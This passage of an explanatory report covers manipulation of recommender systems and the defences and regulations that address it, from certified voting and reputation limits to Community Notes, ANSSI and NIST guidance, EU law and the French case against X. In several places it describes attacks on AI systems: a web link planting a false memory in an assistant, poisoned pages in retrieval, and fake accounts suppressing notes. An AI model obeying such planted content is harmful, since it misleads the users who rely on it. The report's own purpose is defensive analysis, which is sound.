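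Recent work extends robust training to text. *PACT* (2026) defends news recommenders against articles that a language model has rewritten to attract more recommendations. It trains the recommender to give similar scores to different versions of the same article. PACT gave the promoted articles the least exposure in all nine combinations of three attacks and three recommenders, even though the attackers used a family of language models absent from its training. In one comparison, it outperformed the better of two earlier defences by a modest 1.6 to 3 percentage points.

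*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRec, which uses a language model to rate how suspicious each user looks and gives suspicious users less weight during training.

### Letting many models vote

A new attack may defeat any of these training methods. Certified robustness instead guarantees mathematically that a stated number of fake profiles can change recommendations by no more than a stated amount, whatever those profiles contain.

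Suppose a shop divides its users into 100 separate groups and trains one model on each. It then uses each model to generate one recommendation from Ana's history. Sixty models recommend item X and 40 recommend item Y, so the shop shows her X. Each fake account belongs to one group, so it can flip at most one vote. Nine fake accounts can reduce the lead to 51 against 49, and a tenth can produce a tie. The shop can therefore guarantee this recommendation against any nine fake accounts.

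The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a single account can take over a whole model, so the guarantee is reliable but weak. An attacker with 500 accounts could put five in every group, far more than the guarantee covers.

Using more groups would protect against more fake accounts. If a platform with a million users had 10,000 groups, a vote of 6,000 to 4,000 would withstand 999 fake accounts. But each model would learn from only 100 people, so the models would recommend poorly and disagree more often, and fewer users would have a clear majority for any item.

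Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *PORE*, the first recommender with a guarantee that limits how much fake profiles can change its recommendations. It trains multiple models, each on a random sample of users, and recommends the items that the most models choose. For each user, it calculates a number *r* such that at least *r* of the items the user would normally see will stay on the list, however the attacker fills in the fake profiles.

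The vote has little effect on accuracy. With an item-based method, the share of the top ten recommendations that matched users' held-out ratings went from 33.1% to 33.3% on a small MovieLens dataset and from 27.0% to 26.3% on a larger one. But the main experiments used 100,000 models, which would require a lot of computation on a large platform.

Unlike the groups in the voting example, *PORE*'s samples overlap, so one fake account can enter many of them. On the small dataset, each model in the main experiments learned from 200 of 943 users. With one fake account, about 79% of these samples would contain no fakes, but with ten, only 9% would. Smaller samples are less likely to include fakes. On a platform with a million users and 500 fakes, about half of all 1,400-person samples would contain none. However, each model recommends items only to the people in its own sample, so even 100,000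 models would give each user only about 140 votes.

The guarantee also covers only attacks on general recommendation quality. Even if it keeps nine of Ana's ten usual items on her list, the attacker's saucepan can still take the tenth place. Jia and colleagues leave open how to limit the number of users a target item can reach. Their calculation also needs a clean set of ratings, which a platform can't be sure it has. But they assume every fake user can rate the whole catalogue, so a real attack would probably do less damage than the guarantee allows for.

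Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to language models in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their system divides the retrieved pages into groups, answers the question from each group separately and combines the answers. A shopping assistant could compare products this way, so that one poisoned page could affect only one of the answers. A seller who controlled many of the pages could still determine the combined answer.

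### Making accounts earn their influence

Extra accounts are worth little to an attacker if each one starts with almost no influence. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The Influence Limiter*, designed a method that works on top of an existing recommender. It gives every rater a separate reputation with each person who receives recommendations. When rater *j* rates an item, the method limits the effect on the prediction:

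$$\tilde{q}_j = (1 - \beta_j)\,\tilde{q}_{j-1} + \beta_j\, q_j$$

Here *q̃<sub>j−1</sub>* is the prediction before the rating, *q<sub>j</sub>* is what the recommender would predict if it gave the rating full weight, and *β<sub>j</sub>* is the rater's reputation, capped at 1.

Suppose the shop's software estimates a 0.3 chance that Ana will like the saucepan, and a new account's rating would raise this to 0.9. If the account's reputation is 0.01, the prediction rises only to 0.306. When Ana rates the saucepan, the software takes the squared error of 0.3, subtracts that of 0.9, multiplies the result by *β<sub>j</sub>*, and adds the product to the account's reputation. If she dislikes the saucepan, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.81, and the reputation falls to 0.0028. If she likes it, they are 0.49 and 0.01, and the reputation rises to 0.0148.

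An account can't add more error to Ana's predictions than it loses in reputation, and its reputation can't fall below zero. The total damage from *n* fake accounts is therefore at most *n* times their starting reputation. For 500 accounts, the limit is 5 units of squared error if each starts at 0.01, and 0.05 if each starts at 0.0001. An attacker can build up reputation with accurate ratings and then use it for a false one, but the accurate ratings will have improved Ana's predictions by at least as much as they added to the reputation.

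This accounting treats all errors of the same size as equally harmful. An attacker could build a reputation on cheap goods, then use it to sell Ana one expensive product. Her financial loss could outweigh all the earlier benefits.

Honest raters also start with almost no influence. If every rating helped as much as the one Ana agreed with, a rater who started at 0.01 would need about 12 ratings to reach full influence with her, and one who started at 0.0001 would need about 24. Until then, the system discards most of the information their ratings carry about her tastes.

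Resnick and Sami (2008) showed in *The Information Cost of Manipulation-Resistance in Recommender Systems* that any recommender that limits the damage from fake accounts must also discard useful information from genuine raters. If *n* fake accounts can do no more than *c* units of damage, the amount discarded from each genuine rater grows at least in proportion to log(*n*/*c*). Because a logarithm grows slowly, preparing for 50,000 fake accounts instead of 500, while still limiting damage to 1 unit, raises this minimum by only about 74%.

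### Vouching for people

Tournesol, a nonprofit project that recommends YouTube videos, gives more weight to contributors who are likely to be real people. Contributors compare two videos at a time. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Solidago*:

1. An email address from a trusted domain gives a contributor some initial trust.
2. Trusted contributors can vouch for others. Each has only a limited amount of trust to pass on, so vouching for 100 fake accounts does not multiply it by 100.
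3. Contributors without this trust can still take part, but the software limits their combined weight on each video.
4. A modified median limits how far any one contributor can move a video's score.

The median in the last step is the score *m* that minimises

$$\frac{m^2}{2L} + \sum_n w_n\,|m - x_n|$$

where *x<sub>n</sub>* is contributor *n*'s own score for the video, *w<sub>n</sub>* is that person's weight, and *L* is a constant. Adding a contributor with weight *w* moves the video's score by at most *L* × *w*. If *L* is 0.1, a contributor with full weight can move the score by at most 0.1, and 500 fake accounts with a weight of 0.001 each can move it by at most 0.05 in total.

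Such limits depend on giving fake accounts very little trust. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) found that earlier systems, which judge accounts by their links to trusted ones, mostly favour accounts in the same community as the trusted ones. An attacker who forms links close to a trusted account can therefore pass off more fakes, while real people from other communities may look fake. Tournesol's limits on passing trust reduce the first problem, but someone who buys a student's email account would still get the student's trust.

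### Requiring opponents to agree

X's Community Notes relies on agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the algorithm in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's original name. It predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

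The average rating is *μ*, and *i<sub>u</sub>* measures how generous the rater is. The algorithm learns *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* from past ratings, and they roughly represent the political leanings of the rater and the note. The remaining term, *i<sub>n</sub>*, measures support that shared leanings do not explain. X's published rules generally require *i<sub>n</sub>* to reach about 0.40 before X shows the note.

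In a simplified example, two equally large groups of raters have leanings of +1 and −1, and *μ* is 0.5. If everyone in one group finds a note helpful and nobody in the other does, *i<sub>n</sub>* is 0, and adding a thousand more supporters from the first group would not raise it. If 60% of the second group also find the note helpful, it has 80% support overall, but *i<sub>n</sub>* is only 0.3.

The same rule makes it easier for an attacker to block a note than to get one shown. Suppose 20 people on each side rate a note and all find it helpful, which gives an *i<sub>n</sub>* of 0.5. An attacker then adds six accounts whose past votes match one side's and has them rate the note unhelpful. Support on that side falls to 77%, *i<sub>n</sub>* falls to 0.38, and X stops showing the note.

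Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated such attacks in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* and found that 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. The algorithm also withheld a substantial share of helpful notes without any attack. X also discounts raters whose votes often conflict with the final results, but attackers could get round this check by voting honestly on most notes, much as a fake shopper rates ordinary products to look genuine.

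Community Notes decides which notes people see but does not rank their whole feeds. A feed that relied on agreement between opposing sides would need ratings from both for far more posts, but most posts get little attention from people who disagree with the author.

### The cost to newcomers and minorities

A new customer looks much like a new fake account, and a small group of fans looks much like a set of fakes promoting one item, so defences that limit fakes tend to limit these people too. If 30 people in the voting shop share an unusual hobby, at least 70 of the 100 models will have no training data about it. A new customer has given no verdicts, so nobody could have earned a reputation with them under the influence limiter.

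Adversarial training puts less popular items at a disadvantage. In the MovieLens data that Anelli and colleagues used, the most popular fifth of films received 64.5% of the ratings. Each training step raises the score of a film the user rated and lowers the score of a random film the user did not rate. In 100 steps, the popular films' scores rise about 65 times and fall about 20 times, while the other films' scores rise about 35 times and fall about 80 times.

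In ordinary training, these adjustments become very small once most pairs are in the right order. Adversarial training keeps disturbing the order, so the adjustments stay large. In Anelli and colleagues' experiments, it made recommendations less novel, reduced their coverage of the catalogue and increased their bias towards popular items. Some of its gain in accuracy may come from this bias, since a popular film is a safer guess about what somebody will watch next.

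Items also need the most protection when they are new and there is little genuine information about them. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a single malicious reviewer and found that the reviewer did the most damage when items had few earlier honest reviews. A platform could reduce the influence of early reviewers, but it would then learn more slowly from the honest ones.

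That delay can be harmful. Suppose a factory changes the handle on its saucepan and the new handles break. The first one-star reviews, some of them from new accounts, could look just like a competitor's attack. If the shop waits for more established customers to confirm the problem, it will keep recommending a faulty product.

Agreement-based ranking creates a similar problem for minority subjects. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes volunteers had written on X had never been shown. Many of these were probably poor or duplicated other notes. But a good note about local politics in a small language may also go unshown because too few people on either side rate it.

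Platforms can reduce these drawbacks by showing a new item to a few hundred randomly chosen users before ranking it normally. If 1% of all accounts are fake, only about 1% of this group will be, and the attacker cannot choose which fakes are in it. But each trial takes up space that could have gone to an item the platform already knows people like. A shop can also give more weight to ratings from newcomers who have bought the product, though a dishonest seller can refund the purchase.

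## How do security agencies and laws treat these risks?

Platforms mostly choose their own defences against manipulation, but public authorities influence that choice. Cybersecurity agencies publish advice on protecting AI systems, as they do for other software, and lawmakers require platforms to deal with some of the harm their services cause. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a common convention that treats misbehaviour on ordinary input as a safety problem and misbehaviour on malicious input as a security problem. Rescorla adds that the line can blur. This happens easily in a recommender, where a bought click can look identical to a genuine one.

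### The joint risk analysis led by France

*Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* is a clear example of how security agencies treat these risks. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, published it on 7 February 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Nineteen agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it. Fourteen of those countries are European, and the others are Canada, India, Singapore and South Korea. No US agency signed, although the analysis builds on guidelines for secure AI development that the main US and British cybersecurity agencies issued in November 2023.

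ANSSI and its partners sort AI-specific attacks into poisoning, extraction and evasion, which are also the main classes of attack on recommenders. Their definition of poisoning includes changes to a model's parameters, so it covers an employee who alters the model directly as well as a batch of fake accounts. They then describe five scenarios. The analysis never mentions recommender systems, but each scenario has a counterpart in one:

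| Scenario | How it happens | Counterpart in a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised infrastructure | An intruder uses an ordinary technical, organisational or human weakness | Attackers phone Twitter's staff and steal their logins |
| Supply chain attack | A supplier of software, models or services has a weakness | Somebody uploads a malicious package under the name of a PyTorch component |
| Movement between connected systems | An attacker plants instructions in outside content that the AI system reads | A web link tells an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source |
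| Human and organisational failure | Staff trust the system too much, use unapproved AI tools or can no longer work without AI | Engineers watch average accuracy and miss the promotion of one product |
| Malfunction in responses | An attacker compromises a database used for training | Fake accounts add false ratings |

The scenario of human and organisational failure does not require an attacker, but its harm falls mainly on the organisation that uses the AI system. The analysis includes no scenario in which a system works as its owner intends but harms its users.

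Much of the advice from ANSSI and its partners would help a platform that runs a recommender system. They recommend multi-factor authentication for administrators, access rights no wider than each job requires, an inventory of suppliers and datasets, and a way to keep operating without AI. An online shop, for example, could show a best-seller list while engineers remove poisoned data and retrain the model, although attackers can manipulate best-seller lists too.

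Some of the other advice is harder to apply to recommender systems. The analysis recommends human validation where necessary, but nobody could approve every post in a feed. It also recommends securing access to training data. A hospital can do this for its archive of X-rays, which outsiders have no reason to touch, but a shop's recommender learns from purchases and ratings, so customers have to be able to add to its training data.

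The checklist at the end also recommends assessing the security of "re-learning" methods, which suits recommenders better. A shop could hold back new activity for a day and inspect it before training on it. But ByteDance's system updates its model every few minutes, so a day's delay would remove much of its advantage. The checklist also suggests removing or disguising identities in the data where necessary. Netflix did that before its contest, but Narayanan and Shmatikov could still single out individual records.

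None of this is binding, and the signatories offer the analysis only as a contribution to discussion. They also ask governments to fund research on attacks against machine learning, develop testing and certification, and have cybersecurity agencies talk with AI safety institutes. A week later, the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

### Does poisoning take "significant effort"?

In the malfunction scenario, ANSSI and its partners write that poisoning "requires significant effort from the attacker" because developers are getting better at resisting it. They have in mind an attacker who compromises a database, and their example of serious harm is the poisoning of images used in health care or physical security. An outsider would usually have to break in, recruit an insider or tamper with a supplier's data to corrupt such a set of images.

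An attacker can skip that step with a recommender. The attacks in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues inject data, which anyone with an account can do, and ready-made accounts are cheap. ANSSI's phrase is therefore wrong for recommenders if it refers to access to the training data.

It is less clear whether changing the recommendations takes much effort. Lam and Riedl needed very few fake accounts, but they attacked a method from the early 2000s. Xie and colleagues used far more on Amazon book data and reached hardly anyone new. Twitter's trends list was a much easier target. "Significant effort" may therefore fairly describe an attack on a modern personalised feed, especially one that filters out fake activity before training. The phrase is probably wrong for a public list that counts recent posts, or for a product with only three ratings.

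Real attackers may also put in less effort than researchers do. In NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had classified with low confidence, the researchers found 100 that someone had designed to fool it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, and there was no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. People who sell fake likes may not need those methods either if simpler ones earn enough.

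### NIST, MITRE and the draft European standard

Vassilev and colleagues agree with ANSSI that poisoning is difficult in the real world, because the attacker needs control over the training process. They then list cases in which it happened anyway:

- In 2016, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users had poisoned it through conversation.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter.
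- On VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, somebody submitted slightly different samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it.

These systems all kept learning from new data after release, and Vassilev and colleagues treat the cases as a warning about that practice. Most recommenders also learn this way, so they are more like these exceptions than like the typical system.

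The main text of the taxonomy does not discuss recommenders. It dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Lam and Riedl had published experiments with fake MovieLens accounts two years earlier, as had O'Mahony and colleagues. Security researchers and recommender researchers seem to have worked largely separately.

NIST's categories can still describe these attacks. Fake ratings give an attacker control over training data, and a seller who rewrites a listing that a shopping agent will read has control over a resource. Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish poisoning that ruins a whole model, which operators can usually detect from its accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which they call notoriously hard to defend against. Poisoning that promotes one product is targeted. Their suggested defenses against it include access controls,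 checks on the data and records of where the data came from. A platform can't deny its customers access, so it would have to rely more on the checks and records. The taxonomy doesn't cover failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, and NIST's guidance is voluntary.

MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The ATLAS entry on poisoning, *Poison Training Data*, covers attackers who introduce poisoned data through the supply chain or after gaining access to the system. Another entry, *Erode Dataset Integrity*, covers attackers who damage a dataset so that people trust it less and waste time correcting it. Neither entry mentions recommenders, and a customer account that posts false ratings fits the poisoning entry poorly. The VirusTotal case, also in ATLAS, is a closer match because the samples arrived through a public sharing platform.

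MITRE's ATLAS lists poisoned training data among the ways attackers keep a foothold after a company changes its passwords or restarts its systems. This idea applies well to recommenders, where fake engagement can have a similar effect if, as on VKontakte, most of it stays up after the platform deletes the accounts behind it.

European standards bodies are drafting a more demanding standard. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is meant to help developers meet the security requirements of the EU's AI Act. It went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. The draft sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack, including data poisoning. It also has requirements for testing how well a system resists poisoning, and for stating what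 the attacker is assumed to know in the test. Recommender papers would be easier to compare if they all did the same.

The draft defines an AI system as one that produces outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", which in principle includes recommenders, though its scope and definitions do not single them out. It applies to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, but developers of other systems can use it too. It addresses attacks by "unauthorized third parties". Platforms authorise their customers to rate things, so whether a dishonest rating is unauthorised may depend on the platform's terms.

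The general guidance doesn't name recommender systems, which matters because much of its advice depends on keeping outsiders away from the training data.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks to users and society that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

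The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. Consumer protection is one of these fundamental rights, so a very large shop may also have to consider fake reviews.

Article 34, as reprinted by Prighter, requires platforms to consider how the design of their recommenders influences each risk. They must also analyse the effect of "intentional manipulation of their service", including fake or automated use.

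Suppose a video site gives replies a high weight in its ranking, and angry political videos get the most replies. The site has to assess that effect even if every reply is genuine, and it also has to assess the risk that a campaign could buy 20,000 replies to push its video up the feed. Lowering the weight of replies might reduce both problems, while a better detector of fake accounts would help only with the bought replies.

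Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. These can include testing and adapting their recommender systems. These two articles are the basis of the Commission's case against TikTok over the Romanian election.

Neither article sets a technical threshold, so a platform doesn't have to show, for example, that its feed can withstand 500 fake accounts, or report a hit ratio under attack. The law is also vague about which risks count. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that Articles 34 and 35 never mention disinformation. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the law, give coordinated manipulation and fake accounts as examples. The paper argues that researchers and other experts built the current consensus on disinformation over years of discussion. The vague wording lets regulators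 respond to new tactics, but it also leaves much for platforms to decide.

Evidence that the system works is weak so far. Article 35 calls for a regular EU report on the main risks and on good practice in reducing them. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* reports that the first drew on data from the platforms, and that the Commission considered their management of the risks generally effective. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* adds that platforms described a significant rise in covert activity, especially around national elections.

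*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) is much more critical. It points out that the EU report expressly does not assess whether platforms comply with the law, and that it does not identify best practices, which the law requires, or even good ones. Most of the EU report's content was already public. Civil society groups found a similar problem in the platforms' own reports. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* concludes that the second round of these, published in November 2025, showed no substantive progress on elections and civic debate.

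The Digital Services Act covers more of the problem than the security guidance, but is less specific about what to do. A platform's engineers could test against NIST's list of attacks, though they would learn little from the EU report about how much manipulation their feed should withstand.

### The AI Act and the recommenders it left out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to the security agencies' approach. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists several attacks, including data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

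Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will shape the data those systems learn from next. This can happen without an attacker. For example, a job site that shows engineering posts mainly to men will record clicks mainly from men. A model trained on those clicks may then show the posts to even fewer women.

These duties would suit many recommenders, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and few recommenders are on the Act's list. The list includes AI that places targeted job advertisements. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add the recommenders that the largest social media platforms use to suggest content posted by users. This change would have covered TikTok's "For You" feed but not Netflix's home page or Amazon's product suggestions.

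The proposal was dropped during negotiations with member states. The final AI Act leaves regulation of the largest platforms mainly to the Digital Services Act. Under one of the AI Act's recitals, AI built into these platforms is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless it creates significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

If these recommenders had been listed, TikTok would have had to design its feed to resist poisoning and document how it had done so, probably by following a standard like prEN 18282. It must now analyse manipulation in its yearly risk assessment, but it largely chooses its own tests. But listing would also have meant two overlapping sets of risk assessments for the same feed. And because the standard focuses on unauthorised third parties, it would have added little protection against harm from the feed's ordinary design.

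Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies to recommenders whatever their risk class, but it probably doesn't cover a feed that is merely very good at holding attention.

The duties for high-risk systems will also apply later than planned. They were due to apply to listed uses, such as job advertising, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the supporting standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates: 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. If prEN 18282 is published in January 2027 as planned, developers of listed systems will have almost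 11 months to apply it.

### China and the United States

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since March 2022, under provisions issued by its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and three other agencies. Article 14 bans fake accounts, likes, comments and shares, as well as the manipulation of trending lists and search rankings. The bans apply to the companies that run the recommenders, whereas most threat models treat those companies as the victims of manipulation.

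The provisions also bar companies from building recommenders that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require them to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Services that can influence public opinion have to register their algorithms with the regulator. In August 2022 the regulator published brief descriptions of 30 of these algorithms, from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the descriptions contained too little detail for an outsider to test the systems.

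The same provisions require companies to promote "mainstream" values, so they protect both users and the government's control over public debate. A researcher who finds bots promoting a trending topic could cite these provisions, as could an official who objects to the topic. Fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), but the authorities can also order a company to stop publishing new content.

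The United States has no comparable law for recommenders, but it regulates some of the trade in fake engagement. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from buying or selling fake reviews and fake signs of social media influence, such as followers or views from bots or hijacked accounts. Buyers of fake influence break the rule only if they knew or should have known it was fake and used it to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

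The rule concerns what consumers see, so it leaves out some attacks on recommenders. If a saucepan maker uses fake page visits to get its product onto a tent's "also viewed" list, shoppers see no false review or inflated follower count. The rule probably doesn't apply, although the general US ban on deceptive business practices might. The rule probably also doesn't cover a political campaign that buys likes, because the campaign's purpose is not commercial.

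The rule also does not make platforms liable for fake reviews they merely host. Liability falls instead on the people who trade in fake engagement, who may be hard to reach. The provider whose payments Latvian investigators traced, for example, apparently operated from Russia.

### The instruments compared

The table leaves out measures against individual companies, such as the US law requiring TikTok's sale and the French criminal case against X. It covers only Article 15 of the AI Act.

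| Instrument | What it protects | Attacker it assumes | Binding? | Covers harm without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI joint analysis | An organisation's AI systems and data | An intruder, or someone who compromises a supplier or training database | No | Partly: over-reliance and dependence on AI |
| NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues | AI systems and their data | Anyone from an outsider with ordinary access to someone with full knowledge | No | No |
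| ATLAS, by MITRE | AI systems and their data | For poisoning, an intruder or someone who tampers with the supply chain | No | No |
| Draft standard by CEN-CENELEC | High-risk AI systems | Unauthorised third parties | No, and still a draft | No |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Users and society in the EU | Anyone who manipulates the service | Yes, for the largest platforms | Yes, including the effects of recommender design |
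| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems and the people they affect | Unauthorised third parties | Yes, once the duties start | Yes: errors and biased feedback loops |
| China's provisions of 2022 | Users, and state control of public debate | Mainly the platform itself | Yes | Yes: addiction and excessive spending |
| US rule on fake reviews | Consumers and honest competitors | Businesses that trade in fake reviews or influence | Yes | No |

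## When does influencing a recommender count as an attack?

The draft European standard for AI security covers attacks by "unauthorized third parties". That phrase fits someone who breaks into a company's computers. But Twitter allows every user to block other accounts, and a platform's owner is normally entitled to change how its feed ranks posts. Both actions can change what other people see, and critics have called both attacks.

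### A design decision in a catalogue of flaws

Twitter published part of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The next day, according to CyberScoop's *Twitter’s recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds*, an Argentine developer warned that the code allowed "coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse". Unfollows, mutes, blocks and reports all lowered an account's reputation score, so a group could make Twitter recommend someone less by agreeing to block them.

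On 3 April the complaint was added to the CVE list, the public catalogue security teams use to track software flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) calls the effect a denial of service and says that attackers used it in March and April 2023. Twitter replied that letting people block and report accounts, and letting this affect the ranking, was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". MITRE added the reply in June and marked the entry as disputed, but did not withdraw it.

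Twitter had a reasonable argument for using blocks in its ranking. If 500 people block a spammer, the ranking should account for that before the feed shows the spam to anyone else. A ranking that ignored blocks would depend more on engagement, and people also engage with posts that annoy them.

However, a deliberate design can still be a vulnerability. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop intruders from guessing, but a stranger can then lock out the real owner by entering wrong passwords. MITRE's separate list of common software weaknesses includes lockout rules that make this too easy, even though those rules are deliberate. The developer similarly complained that a Twitter rule meant to protect users let strangers hurt an account, and that its owner could do nothing about it.

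NIST rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, with a high impact on availability and none on integrity. But under NIST's own taxonomy, demoting a single target violates integrity. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation of the flaw as "none", which contradicts the description in the same entry.

There is little public evidence that anyone has used the flaw successfully. A contributor to Byline Times (2025) described bots that replied to a user's posts on X and immediately blocked the user, whose engagement then fell, but acknowledged that it was hard to know whether the blocks were responsible. X's 2026 ranking formula still includes the disputed design choice of counting predicted blocks, mutes and reports against a post.

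### Fans, boycotts and the "Not Interested" button

Many people try to steer recommenders openly. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. Players on Steam post negative reviews to protest against a game or the platform's policies. Other people share screenshots of a harmful post to avoid giving the original more engagement. In an earlier study that the paper cites, music fans who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data could make a little-known artist much more visible by reordering their playlists, and those fans and playlists could all be genuine.

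People who only want to train their own feed can also affect what others see. If Ana hides every cookery video because she is bored with them, a collaborative filter may learn to show fewer of them to people like her. De Toni and colleagues note that users often expect negative feedback to reduce similar content without penalising its creator.

They tested what an organised group could do with a "Not Interested" button. The recommender in their experiment predicts how likely each user is to flag an item and filters out items above a cutoff. To set the cutoff *λ*, the software looks at the flags of *Q* past users and picks the most lenient value for which

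$$\frac{Q}{Q+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{Q+1} \le \alpha$$

Here *R̂*(*λ*) is the average share of flagged items in those users' recommendations, and *α* is the highest share the platform promises to allow.

Suppose the platform promises a rate of at most 1% and checks 1,000 users, who flag an average of 0.9% of what they see. The left side is 0.999%, just within the limit. If ten of these users then agree to flag 20% of what they see, the average rises to 1.09% and the left side to 1.19%. The software must then use a stricter cutoff, which also removes items that other users would have liked.

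On data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, 40 coordinated users reduced the quality of other people's rankings by up to 20%. They made up about 1% of users and flagged at most 1% of the items they saw, which is still about 500 times the usual rate because users rarely flag anything. They could not target a particular group of videos for suppression, since the cutoff does not depend on a video's group.

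The 40 users forged nothing. The platform also kept its promise to limit unwanted items, because false flags only make the filter stricter, so defining an attack as breaking a system's guarantee would miss this attack. De Toni and colleagues use "collective" and "adversaries" interchangeably, which makes sense in a mathematical model where a click has the same effect whatever the user's motive. But a platform deciding whether to suspend the 40 accounts needs a clearer distinction between the two.

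### Deception, coordination, automation or harm

Each of these four signs is common in attacks, but none of them works as a definition:

| Sign | Manipulation without it | Legitimate behaviour with it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A crowd openly agrees to block a critic so that fewer people see her posts | Somebody watches random videos to stop a site from profiling him |
| Coordination | One seller puts a false sales figure in a listing that shopping agents read | Fans agree to move a little-known band up their playlists |
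| Automation | Shoppers write five-star reviews by hand in return for a refund | Software blocks known harassers for everyone who subscribes to a shared list |
| Harm | A seller buys fake likes, but the platform ignores them | Customers truthfully report that a saucepan's handle breaks |

The shared blocklist is an especially hard case for the CVE entry. It is coordinated and automated, it harms the reputation of everyone on it, and it sends Twitter the same signals as a hostile campaign. Most people would still call it self-defence. But if the list's maintainer adds a personal enemy, thousands of subscribers could unknowingly damage an innocent account.

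Platforms do better by combining signs. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires both coordination and deception about who is acting, so it excludes the fans and the blocklist. The definition also needs to cover hidden payment. De Toni and colleagues cite prices of $0.80 to $3.00 to hire 100 real people to engage with a profile. Those people may use their own names, but nobody else can tell that they were paid.

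This combination still does not cover a crowd that acts openly. Meta has a separate rule against mass reporting, and in 2021 it removed a network in Vietnam that filed false complaints against critics of the government.

A platform can also limit what each click does, without judging why somebody clicked. De Toni and colleagues gave every user a separate cutoff, so one person's flags no longer set the filter for everybody else, which reduced the damage. Twitter could likewise have let a block affect only what the blocker sees. But the platform then learns less from its users' warnings, so more people have to encounter a spammer before they can block him.

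### The French case against X

A platform's owner can promote a post by having its ranking changed directly, without fake accounts or a crowd of users. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of his posts drew fewer views than one by President Biden.

French prosecutors are investigating whether changes to X's feed could be a crime. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) describes two complaints they received on 12 January 2025. Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament in Emmanuel Macron's party, objected to unexplained changes to the algorithm and to Musk's personal interventions. A cybersecurity director in the French public administration alleged that a major change had led to a surge of hateful content and was meant to skew democratic debate.

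In July 2025 the Parquet de Paris (2025), the city's public prosecutor, announced an investigation of X for suspected tampering with the operation of an automated data processing system and fraudulent extraction of data from one. X denied the allegations and called the case politically motivated. It also refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm and data on users' posts, and questioned the motives of the researchers it said the authorities planned to consult.

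Investigators searched X's French offices on 3 February 2026. The Parquet de Paris (2026) also invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. X again denied any wrongdoing, and Musk did not attend. On 6 May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge, and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Formal investigation comes before any decision on a trial.

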